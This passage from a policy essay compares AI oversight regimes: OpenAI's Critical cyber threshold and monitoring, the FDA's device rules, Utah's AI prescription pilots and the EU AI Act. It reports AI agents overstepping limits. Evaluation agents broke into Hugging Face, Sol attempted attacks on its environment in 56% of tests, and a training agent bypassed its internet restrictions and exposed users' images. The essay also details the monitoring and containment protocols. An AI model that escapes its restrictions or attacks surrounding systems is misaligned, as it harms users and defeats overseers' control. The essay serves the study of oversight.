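| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training, kept its largest planned run on hold, and said it would revise the framework |
| 28 August | Restarted the large training run |
| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
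| 3 September | Released Astra |

The paused training was reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the larger runs the company held back were for future versions of Astra. Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at the Critical threshold, to allow time to work out further safeguards. By that account OpenAI only partly kept the commitment, because it paused some of Astra's development and continued the rest. The framework's 2025 text is a little more permissive, requiring a halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. On 7 August the company introduced stricter controls and stopped only the work that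 didn't yet meet them, so it could argue that it had met the condition almost at once.

OpenAI also attributes much of the delay to the Hugging Face incident. *Path to Astra* links the two-week pause to it, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the release slipped by some weeks "because everything was paused after Hugging Face". Without the incident, the threshold might have caused a much shorter delay. The measures that clearly followed from the threshold are the public warning, the pause of non-compliant Astra work, and monitoring of every use of Astra with tools.

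OpenAI's evidence that Astra had reached the Critical threshold was strong but disputable. Astra scored 100% on a test of writing attacks for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had already seen some of the answers, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. With experts directing the assessment, it broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. A company that wanted to avoid declaring the threshold crossed could have argued that these results fell short of "many" critical systems. OpenAI declared it crossed, which counts against the simplest version of the incentive argument. But the declaration was also relatively easy to make, because OpenAI itself decided which safeguards would be enough.

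To justify the release, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests in tests designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. Roughly one request in twelve still got past Astra's refusals, so OpenAI added classifiers, monitoring and limits on who could use the most advanced cyber abilities. In another test, based on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. These results are encouraging, but a model could behave better in a test than in an unfamiliar situation, and OpenAI chose both the tests and the pass mark for a model it wanted to release.

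The threshold seems to have worked roughly as the 2025 revision intended. It led OpenAI to slow some work and add safeguards, then allowed a release 27 days after the first warning. Under the 2023 version, OpenAI would have had to lower Astra's rating to Medium before deploying it. Safeguards could count towards lowering the rating, so the two rules may be more similar than they look. But the 2023 version defined Medium in writing, while OpenAI's leadership now decides in each case what "sufficiently minimize" means.

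Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's slowdown with Anthropic's decision, six months earlier, to drop its commitment to pause. Anthropic later delayed the first stage of training for a new model by six weeks and said that no safety incident had prompted the delay, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on TechCrunch. A company can evidently pause without a rule that requires it, but a rule gives outsiders a way to tell when it should have paused.

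### Monitoring only the work that seemed riskiest

The Hugging Face incident exposed a weakness in a requirement that depends on context. Until then, OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the work it judged most dangerous. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes this work as internal use of the company's most advanced models and the training of such models by reinforcement learning. The focus was sensible because this work combined capable models with tools, sensitive systems and network access, but it left some uses of models with tools unmonitored.

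The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an evaluation of their hacking ability, which falls into neither group. OpenAI later tested the safeguards its public products had at the time and concluded that they would have prevented the incident. If that's right, the company already had adequate protection but had not applied it to the evaluation.

OpenAI then required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. For Astra, it extended this requirement to every use with tools. Nobody now has to judge whether a particular evaluation is risky enough to monitor.

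1. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces.
2. If they find something concerning, automated investigators examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and what it did before.
3. A likely breach of a critical security boundary alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system noticing a problem.
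4. If the teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they should pause the work.

OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. If the work that looked riskiest made up 40% of the total, monitoring only that part would take 8% as much computing power as all the work, and monitoring the rest would take another 12%. That is a lot of extra computing, but it protects against a wrong guess about which work is dangerous. A classifier doesn't tire as a human reviewer does, but the teams in the third step could if wider monitoring sends them many more false alarms.

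The new threshold also has gaps, since it leaves out models less capable than Sol and somebody has to decide whether each new model meets it. It also did not end the problems. According to the Chinese report, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again in September, after several safety incidents. In one, an agent training on search tasks bypassed its internet restrictions and used public chatbot services, which exposed users' images. Some of these incidents may have begun before the new monitoring was fully in place.

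In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's safeguards from training to release, starting with containment. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI now trains models without internet access. It automatically stops the work if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and it can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Cutting off the network is a blunter requirement than monitoring, but it still works when the monitor misses something.

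The formal policy has not kept up with these changes. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching thresholds it first imagined in 2023 (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). As of early December, the company does not appear to have published a new version. OpenAI's requirements for itself are spread across the 2025 framework and a series of later posts. Its separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its legal duties and uses thresholds of computing power, which the Preparedness Framework does not depend on.

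### A threshold shared between companies

If competition makes companies reluctant to stop alone, they could agree to stop at the same point. The Information reported in *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in October about three proposals the industry had discussed. It doubted that the developers would easily agree. The most specific public proposal since then is in *Perplexity and Intelligence* by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), who wants developers to promise not to cross common limits until they have better ways to understand and monitor AI behaviour.

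Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. If a text has N tokens and the model gave each actual token tᵢ a probability p(tᵢ), based on the tokens before it, the average loss is

ℓ = −(1/N) Σ ln p(tᵢ),

and the perplexity is e^ℓ. Lower is better. OpenAI's loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76, where its models began to solve open mathematical problems. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as the formula does, the perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. A model with a perplexity of 2.1 is on average about as unsure as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

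A company can calculate a model's loss more precisely than it can measure a capability such as "Critical cyber ability", but the loss doesn't show what the model can do. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, but admits he doesn't know what they will be. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, points out that Pachocki doesn't suggest where the first limit should be or when it should apply.

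Loss per token is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026) explains in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 95. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their average losses are 0.95 and 0.76. A limit of 0.80 would stop the second model but not the first. Dividing by the number of characters would fix this, but the companies would still have to test on the same text. OpenAI uses its own private code, which keeps the answers out of the training data but also prevents outsiders from checking the score.

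A more serious problem is that the measure leaves out the later stages of training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), an analysis on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, welcomes the proposal as a useful start but notes that OpenAI's score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The models improved enormously over that period, mostly through later training and longer reasoning, so a limit based on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of that progress. Pachocki does propose combining perplexity with other measurements.

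In Anthropic's reply on 4 December, its cofounder Jared Kaplan compared two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Both have a loss near 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. Kaplan warned that if companies capped only the first stage of training, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which teaches models to pursue high scores and could be more dangerous.

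OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, published on 30 November, proposes a broader version, with limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards at each threshold, and the limits would change as confidence in safety grew. Shared standards would also keep a cautious company from falling behind, a problem the competitor exceptions are meant to solve by letting everyone relax their safeguards. But Altman and Brockman don't explain who would enforce the limits or name an outside body to check the results.

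Kaplan's reply does include outside evaluators working inside the companies. OpenAI had already started a similar pilot, which it announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. In the pilot, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire examine OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring and its models' alignment. Evaluators with that kind of access could also check whether a model has crossed a threshold, and they would have less to lose than the company by saying that it has.

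## Approving a medical device for a stated use and for planned changes

When an AI company tests its own model against its own threshold, it also decides what the result means. A maker of medical software usually has to convince a regulator instead, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA authorises a device for a stated use. For example, it might authorise a program to look for one eye disease, in adults with diabetes, in photographs from one model of camera. To sell the same program for children or for a different disease, the maker has to apply again.

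Congress set up this system in 1976, so there is a long record of how it works and how it weakens.

### Three classes with preset duties

The maker first states the device's intended use, which covers what the device does, which patients it is for and who uses it. The device's regulatory class depends on that use and on the risk of a mistake.

| Class | Typical device | Preset duties |
|---|---|---|
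| I | Tongue depressor | Register the device, label it honestly and report serious harm; usually no review before sale |
| II | Software that marks suspicious areas on a scan | The same, plus controls for that type of device, such as performance tests; usually FDA clearance before sale |
| III | Pacemaker | The same general duties, plus FDA approval based on evidence that the device is safe and effective |

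FDA makes nearly all the judgements at the start. Once it has put a type of device in Class II, the duties for that class apply, and nobody reassesses the risk each time a doctor uses one. Dayos did the same on a small scale with its support tickets.

### How far the software drives the decision

In 2014 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, proposed a finer risk scale for medical software. It rates software by how serious the patient's condition is and how much the software influences the decision, with Category IV as the highest risk.

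| Patient's condition | Treats or diagnoses | Drives the decision | Informs the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Software can inform a decision by giving the clinician more information to consider, or drive it by guiding the next step, for example by identifying the patients who need another test.

A program that helps a doctor choose a type of over-the-counter drug for a patient's hay fever belongs in category I, because the condition isn't serious and the doctor makes the choice. A program that diagnoses diabetic retinopathy (damage to the eye's blood vessels that can lead to blindness) from photographs of the retina belongs in category III, because the condition is serious and no doctor interprets the images.

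If an eye specialist used the second program's output as one opinion among several, the program would only inform the decision and would drop to category I. The matrix therefore takes human review into account, and removing that review moves this product up two categories. The US classes don't follow the matrix exactly. FDA put a real product like the second program in Class II.

### Decision support that a clinician can check

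A 2016 law takes some software out of device regulation altogether. In FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the current guidance on that law, there are four conditions, and a program has to meet all of them:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as test results and treatment guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional and doesn't replace or direct that person's judgement.
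4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, and so not rely mainly on the software.

For the fourth condition, FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm and what data they used. It also recommends that the program show the clinician what is missing or odd in the patient's record, with the most relevant facts first.

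Whether FDA regulates a program also depends on how urgent the decision is. A program that estimates a patient's future risk of a heart attack or similar event, for a doctor to consider, can fall outside device regulation. If the same program predicts an event in the next 24 hours, FDA treats it as a device. A clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to check the program's reasoning, and FDA notes that urgency increases automation bias.

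The exemption makes sense if clinicians catch the software's mistakes. But the fourth condition concerns what the developer intends the software to let clinicians do, and a developer can meet it by supplying a clear explanation. FDA says some developers may need usability tests, but the guidance doesn't call for routinely measuring how often clinicians catch a wrong recommendation. If clinicians stop reading the explanations, the software still qualifies for the exemption, even though patients have lost the clinician's check as well as the regulator's.

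### A system that diagnoses on its own

A regulator can instead require evidence that the software works without a clinician. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first system to diagnose diabetic retinopathy without a doctor interpreting the images. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either a visit to an eye specialist or another screening in 12 months. It gives no diagnosis if the images are too poor. The authorisation covered adults with diabetes who had no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy.

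Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) reported the evidence in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. They enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites. The camera operators had never photographed retinas and received four hours of training, much as staff in a normal clinic would. Professional photographers then took more extensive images of the same eyes, and an independent reading centre graded those images to establish who had the disease.

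Before the trial, the researchers set minimum targets of 85% for sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom the system finds) and 82.5% for specificity (the share of people without it whom the system clears). The main analysis included 819 people, 198 of whom had more than mild retinopathy. The system's sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity was 90.7%. There was considerable uncertainty in the sensitivity estimate, which had a 95% interval of 81.8% to 91.2%.

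In a clinic where 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, a system this accurate would find 87 of them and miss 13. It would also refer about 84 people who don't have it. Whether that is good enough depends on the alternative, which for many patients with diabetes is no eye examination.

The sensitivity is close to the 89% catch rate that Anthropic reported for auto mode, but it is better evidence because it was measured on real patients, the targets were set in advance, and an outside group decided the right answers.

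### Listing changes before making them

A trial describes one version of a program, and developers of AI like to keep improving theirs. A predetermined change control plan lets them do so within limits. The maker submits the plan with its application, and if FDA authorises it, the maker can later carry out the listed changes without applying again. The agency's current version of the rules is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, a regulatory expert's account of the slightly earlier version, goes through the three parts:

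- **The modifications.** The maker lists a limited number of specific changes, with the performance it expects from each and how it will deliver them to users.
- **The protocol.** It states how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and install the update. The test data must be independent of the training data and come from several sites.
- **The impact assessment.** It compares the device with and without each change, covers the risks of harm and bias, and considers what happens when all the changes accumulate.

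Suppose the maker of an eye-disease program plans to retrain it for a second camera. The plan keeps the minimums of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, and the maker tests the update on 800 patients, 200 of whom have the disease. For comparison, assume that the old version would perform on these patients as it did in the trial.

| | Old version | Update |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 87.2% | 83.0% (166 of 200) |
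| Specificity | 90.7% | 94.0% (564 of 600) |
| Correct results out of 800 | About 719 | 730 |

The maker can't install the update under the plan because its sensitivity is below 85%, even though it gives more correct results. The separate limit on sensitivity prevents the maker from accepting more missed disease in exchange for fewer false alarms.

The rule on failed tests could let a maker retest the same model until it passes, which would defeat the purpose of testing. According to Baumhardt, only an "unresolvable" failure blocks a change. The maker can test again if it fixes the problem or traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. An update with a true sensitivity of 83% has about a one in four chance of scoring 85% or more on a fresh set of 200 patients, and a better than even chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. A careful plan would therefore also limit retests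 and require the maker to report all of them.

A maker still needs a new application to make a change that isn't in the plan or to change the plan itself. Changes to the intended use generally need one too, although FDA may allow some adjustments to the indications (the conditions and patients the device is for). A maker that departs from its plan without permission risks enforcement action. FDA publishes a summary of the plan so customers can see which changes to expect.

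### Whether a plan could cover less human review

A hospital might want a doctor to check every result for the first year and a tenth of them after that. Under FDA's approach, this reduction would probably need a new application, because a program that helps a doctor diagnose has a different intended use from one that diagnoses alone. In a 2019 discussion paper on changes to AI devices, FDA gave almost this case, a move from aiding a diagnosis to making a definitive one, as an example of a changed intended use.

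Tests of a doctor and a program together don't show how the program performs alone, since the doctor may have been correcting it. The maker would need to record what the program recommended before the doctor intervened and compare it with the right answer.

The structure of a plan would still allow such a change, however. The plan would list the reduction, the test and the result that permits it. Utah has authorised something close to this for Nolla Health, whose app prescribes acne treatment. According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), two doctors independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For up to 500 more, a doctor reviews every case afterwards. Finally, doctors review a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a human. Each step requires 95% agreement with the doctors, no serious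 adverse events and written approval from the state.

These conditions are clear, but 100 cases is a small sample. An app that doctors would agree with only 93% of the time in the long run would still have about a 29% chance of reaching 95% agreement in its first 100 cases. Even if none of the first 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could be as high as about 3%, which may be tolerable for acne cream but not for blood thinners.

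### Utah's prescription-renewal pilot

Utah's best-known pilot does include blood thinners. In that pilot, the company Doctronic has used an AI chatbot since January 2026 to renew prescriptions for state residents. The patient proves their identity and photographs the old label, and the system checks the label against pharmacy records. It then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and changes in health. If it finds the renewal appropriate, it can send the pharmacy a prescription for a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, and it refers difficult cases to a doctor.

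The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The parties signed it in October 2025 for 12 months, and it can be extended once, by up to a year.

| Phase | Patients | Doctor's review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before the pharmacy receives it |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
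| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

The signed agreement sets the first phase at 250 patients overall, although press coverage, including a report by Medical Economics (2026), put it at 250 renewals in each drug class. The list has about 190 drugs, so if requests were spread evenly, the three blood thinners that later worried the state's experts would account for about four of the 250 patients. The system could then finish the phase with a good record but almost no experience of its riskiest drugs.

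The agreement also names measures, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but doesn't set the score that would end a phase. The state has since said that Doctronic must show "consistent safety" first. This leaves much more to judgement than Nolla's 95% does.

The pilot was still in phase one seven months after launch. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the doctor asked for more information, a second doctor reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. Doctors thought the AI was right in 69% of the cases it declined to renew and too cautious in the rest.

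This would pass a 95% test using the 97% figure, but not using the first doctor's 91%. The 97% includes renewals that one doctor approved but the other doubted. Out of 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend 720 renewals, and neither doctor would be satisfied with about 22 of them. In phase three, a sample of 5–10% would include one or two of those 22.

Most of the disagreements between Doctronic's AI and the doctors reviewing it may be harmless. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents and rated the known disagreements from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". But the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and they judged the AI's recommendation from facts the AI had collected. They may have agreed with the AI because it was right or because they deferred to it. Having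 some doctors decide before they see the recommendation would help to distinguish these explanations. The state has begun an independent review of the data, which addresses part of an early criticism by Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy, in Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

### Borrowing safety from a review that will end

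In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter urging the state to suspend the pilot, which they had learned of only after the agreement was in place. The state refused the next day. According to the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the program was already operating safely because a doctor reviewed every renewal. That was a fair answer about phase one, but the board also worried about the AI renewing prescriptions without a doctor, which the pilot is supposed to lead to.

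The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) uses the same reasoning to address whether Doctronic should have to see a patient's full health record. Pharmacy records show which drugs a patient collected, but not recent kidney tests or a new diagnosis. The Office acknowledged that the missing information matters most for long-term conditions, which are the cases the pilot handles. It still recommended only encouraging patients to share their records or book a free video appointment, and recording their reasons if they refuse.

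The Office argued in part that ordinary care is less thorough than critics imagine. Doctors often clear refill requests from a queue with little individual review, and Utah's pharmacists can issue some emergency refills from pharmacy records alone. A strict rule could also shut out people without a regular doctor, about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate, and running out of medicine can also cause harm. These are good reasons, but the Office also relied on the doctors' review in phase one and on the exclusion of the riskiest drugs. When phase one ends, that review will no longer support the lighter rule on records, but the rule will stay in place unless someone reopens it.

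The Office proposed firmer terms for some drugs. It wanted to remove flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and similar drugs. Before renewing any of the three blood thinners, the AI would ask about bleeding, new medicines and planned surgery, and refer any "yes" to a doctor. Patients would also need current laboratory results and a doctor's visit at about 90 days. These are minimums that a reassuring conversation with the chatbot can't remove. A later presentation by the State of Utah lists one drug removed, clearer procedures for certain others, better access to health records and new terms on liability.

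Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after doctors called some refusals too cautious. That might well be an improvement, but the earlier figure for how often doctors agreed with the system wouldn't fully apply, because they reviewed a different version. Fierce Healthcare also describes phase two as a 10% sample, whereas the agreement requires a review of every renewal. If that is a change of plan and not a reporting error, doctors would check about 100 of the next 1,000 patients' renewals.

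In October Utah approved three more pilots, which could eventually provide care plans and drugs without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). Mello had warned of such "scope creep" in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, saying that approving one use of AI soon leads to a larger role than anyone first planned.

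A draft state law from November would at least make the levels explicit. It divides clinical AI by what the system does before a clinician decides, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). "Meaningful review" would require a licensed provider to evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before the patient receives it. Phases two and three of the Doctronic pilot wouldn't qualify, because the doctor reviews the output afterwards.

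The FDA could also have taken up the case, because its guidance treats software that makes recommendations directly to patients as a device. But a device rule protects patients only if the regulator chooses to apply it, and Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the agency has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

### Clearance by similarity and modest claims

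Federal device rules have also weakened in less visible ways. To get clearance for most Class II devices that need it, the maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, with the same intended use and no new technology that raises different questions of safety or effectiveness. A new blood-pressure cuff therefore doesn't need a new trial. But each newly cleared device can serve as the comparison for the next, so small differences add up.

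Suppose an eye-disease program finds 87% of cases, and the regulator accepts each new version if it is no more than two percentage points worse than the one before. After five new versions, each two points worse, the program finds only 77%. If the regulator had also required a minimum of 85%, it would have rejected the second new version.

The best-known warning is a recalled hip implant, which *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced back through more than five decades and 95 earlier devices. AI products also descend from earlier devices. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices and their 510(k) predicate networks* (Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger, 2023) found that more than a third of those it studied were cleared by direct comparison with a device without AI. Such a comparison isn't necessarily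 unsafe, since FDA can still ask for performance data, but the older device's record is little help in predicting how a learned model fails.

A maker can also get lighter regulatory treatment by claiming less for its device. It can describe a program as supporting a doctor's decision instead of making it, or leave out any mention of emergencies. The claim may be honest when the maker writes it, but doctors can generally use a legally sold device for other purposes, and a busy hospital may come to treat the "support" as the decision, which amounts to reclassification.

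FDA has also amended the rule. Its 2022 guidance generally treated software as a device if it offered a single recommendation rather than a list of options. Since January 2026, the agency has not intended to enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This removes an incentive to pad the list with poor options, but it also gives the clinician less reason to stop and compare. According to the National Law Review, FDA also removed most of the language that automatically disqualified software for urgent decisions under the third condition, though urgency still counts against it under the fourth.

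### When clinicians defer to AI or lose practice

All these rules rely on clinicians to catch the software's mistakes when they review its output. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this by asking 27 radiologists to grade 50 breast scans with suggestions from what they were told was an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced readers graded about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figure fell from 82% to 45%. This was a laboratory exercise with no patients at stake and more errors than a good product would make, so real performance could be better or worse.

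Clinicians might also lose the skill they need to disagree with the AI. The most discussed evidence is a colonoscopy study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that highlights possible growths on the screen. Doctors then used it for some examinations and not for others, depending on the date. The researchers looked at examinations done without AI and compared the three months before the tool was introduced with the three months after. They measured how often the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

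| Examinations | Number | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 10.5. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers suggest that people who get used to the tool become less attentive and motivated when it is off.

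The study was observational, and critics have offered other explanations. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been more rushed. The patients also differed in ways that the researchers' adjustments for age and sex could have missed. Three months seems a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill, though their habits might have changed.

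Another reason for caution is that detection was lower after the AI was introduced even in examinations that used it, as the last row of the table shows. The doctors' attention may have slipped too far for the tool to make up for it, or something else about the second period may have made adenomas harder to find. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months and then test all of them without it.

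The result gives anyone writing an oversight requirement a reason to measure how much skill people lose, but it is not yet a reliable estimate of that loss. It matters most where doctors take over only for difficult cases, since they may see too few ordinary ones to keep up their skills.

### What does not carry over to general-purpose agents

Device regulation depends on a stated use, and a general-purpose agent doesn't have one. In one afternoon, a hospital administrator might ask the same agent to tidy a spreadsheet, then sort patients by urgency, then reorder a drug. The agent would go from being non-medical software to being in one of the higher categories of the risk matrix. A single class for the agent would be too strict for the spreadsheet work or too lax for sorting patients.

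Agents are also harder to test than the eye program. The eye-disease trial needed 819 people to evaluate one question with two main answers. If an agent performs 500 kinds of task, testing each one as thoroughly would take about 410,000 cases, and for many tasks no reading centre could supply the right answer. An agent that meets an obstacle may try a different tool, which the eye program can't do. Agents are also exposed to prompt injection, a danger that a trial with cooperative patients doesn't measure.

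Planned changes are also harder to approve for agents. A retrained eye program can be tested on the one task it does, but when a vendor replaces the model inside an agent, the way it does every task changes at once, and a short list of planned modifications can't describe the effects.

A firm can get some of the benefit by giving an agent a narrow job. "Pays invoices from approved suppliers, up to $500 each" is close to an intended use, and the firm could test the agent on past invoices, set limits for updates and list in advance what would justify fewer approvals. But the eye program stays within its use because it has no other abilities, whereas an invoice agent with an email account and a web browser can do much more than pay invoices. The firm would have to limit the agent's permissions to the intended use as well as state that use in its policy.

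## Writing the duty of oversight into law

The European Union's AI Act takes much of its structure from product-safety law, including the idea that a product's stated use determines its maker's duties. Unlike device regulation, it covers AI in general. It sets both a graded duty of human oversight and a fixed number of human checkers, so readers can compare the two designs within one statute.

### A graded duty and a two-person rule

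Article 14, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires high-risk AI systems to have oversight measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider, which develops the system or has it developed, builds in some of these measures and specifies others for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it isn't working properly, override its output and stop it. These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate".

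Paragraph 5 adds a fixed rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

Suppose a stadium turns someone away after a false match. To prove a breach of the two-person rule, a regulator needs the record of that match. If only one person confirmed it, the stadium broke the rule, however low the risk seemed. Under the graded duty, the regulator has to establish how much oversight the risk, autonomy and context required, then show that the measures fell short. The provider can dispute both steps, and it usually knows the system better than the regulator does.

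The two-person rule is easier to enforce, but the record doesn't establish that the checks worked. If each checker wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and their errors are independent, 4% get past both. If the second checker trusts the first, 20% get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the formula for two AI models that share blind spots gives 12%. The log would contain two confirmations in all three scenarios, so a regulator who wants to enforce the requirement to check "separately" has to find out how the second person decided.

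The rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which are probably among the most consequential uses of the technology. It doesn't apply in these areas where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. That decision is at least made in law, rather than by the officer looking at the match.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests for the graded duty, from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether the oversight works. The difference matters because a provider can satisfy a checklist with a stop button and a training slide. For example, Article 14 requires the system to let overseers "remain aware" of automation bias, but the survey of developers suggests that knowing about a risk isn't enough to make people review carefully.

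A regulator could learn more from an experiment, such as planting 100 wrong outputs and counting how many the overseers catch. If they caught ten, it would be hard to argue that people can "effectively" oversee the system, as Article 14(1) requires. But the Act sets no minimum catch rate, so the provider could still argue that ten was enough for a system with modest risks.

### The list of high-risk uses

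These requirements apply only to high-risk systems. In the notation used for the invoice rules, Article 14 requires L = 0 for a system outside that category and L = f(risk, autonomy, context) for one inside it. Article 14 therefore uses a fixed threshold to decide which systems the graded duty covers.

Under Article 6 of the EU AI Act, an AI system can count as high-risk in two ways. It can be a safety component of a regulated product, or such a product itself, if the product needs an outside safety assessment. It can also have a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education and the administration of justice.

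A system on the list can still avoid being classified as high-risk if it poses no significant risk and meets one of four conditions, such as performing only a narrow procedural task or preparing material for someone else's assessment. But a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, regardless of its other features.

The provider decides whether its own system meets a condition for exemption and, as the law firm Freshfields explains, can declare that the system isn't high-risk. It must then document the assessment, register the system and show the documents to the authorities on request. An agent that converts applicants' CVs into a standard format might qualify, but one that ranks the applicants almost certainly wouldn't. A provider that wants to avoid the duty of oversight therefore has a reason to describe a ranking agent as a formatting tool.

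### How an agent with many uses passes or misses the gate

The Act has no legal category for agents. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, the duties depend on the field an agent works in, what it does to the outside world and whose rights it affects. Its classification of common agents, applied to the firm with the invoice agent, gives these results:

| What the agent does | High-risk? |
|---|---|
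| Matches invoices to orders and pays them | Not by itself |
| Assesses people's creditworthiness | Yes |
| Screens job applicants | Yes |
| Writes, tests and uploads code | Not by itself |

The AI Act's oversight duty in Article 14 therefore doesn't cover the forged invoice case, even if the firm loses all the money in its account. It also doesn't cover most of the coding agents in the evidence on approval prompts. Other laws, including data protection law, may still apply.

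*Regulating AI Agents* gives another example of harm that the gate misses. Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine, and Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to staff who asked. An improved version that Anthropic tried at the Wall Street Journal lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. A person approving the discounts one at a time might have found each one reasonable. The losses were small, but the same behavior would be expensive in an agent that negotiates with suppliers.

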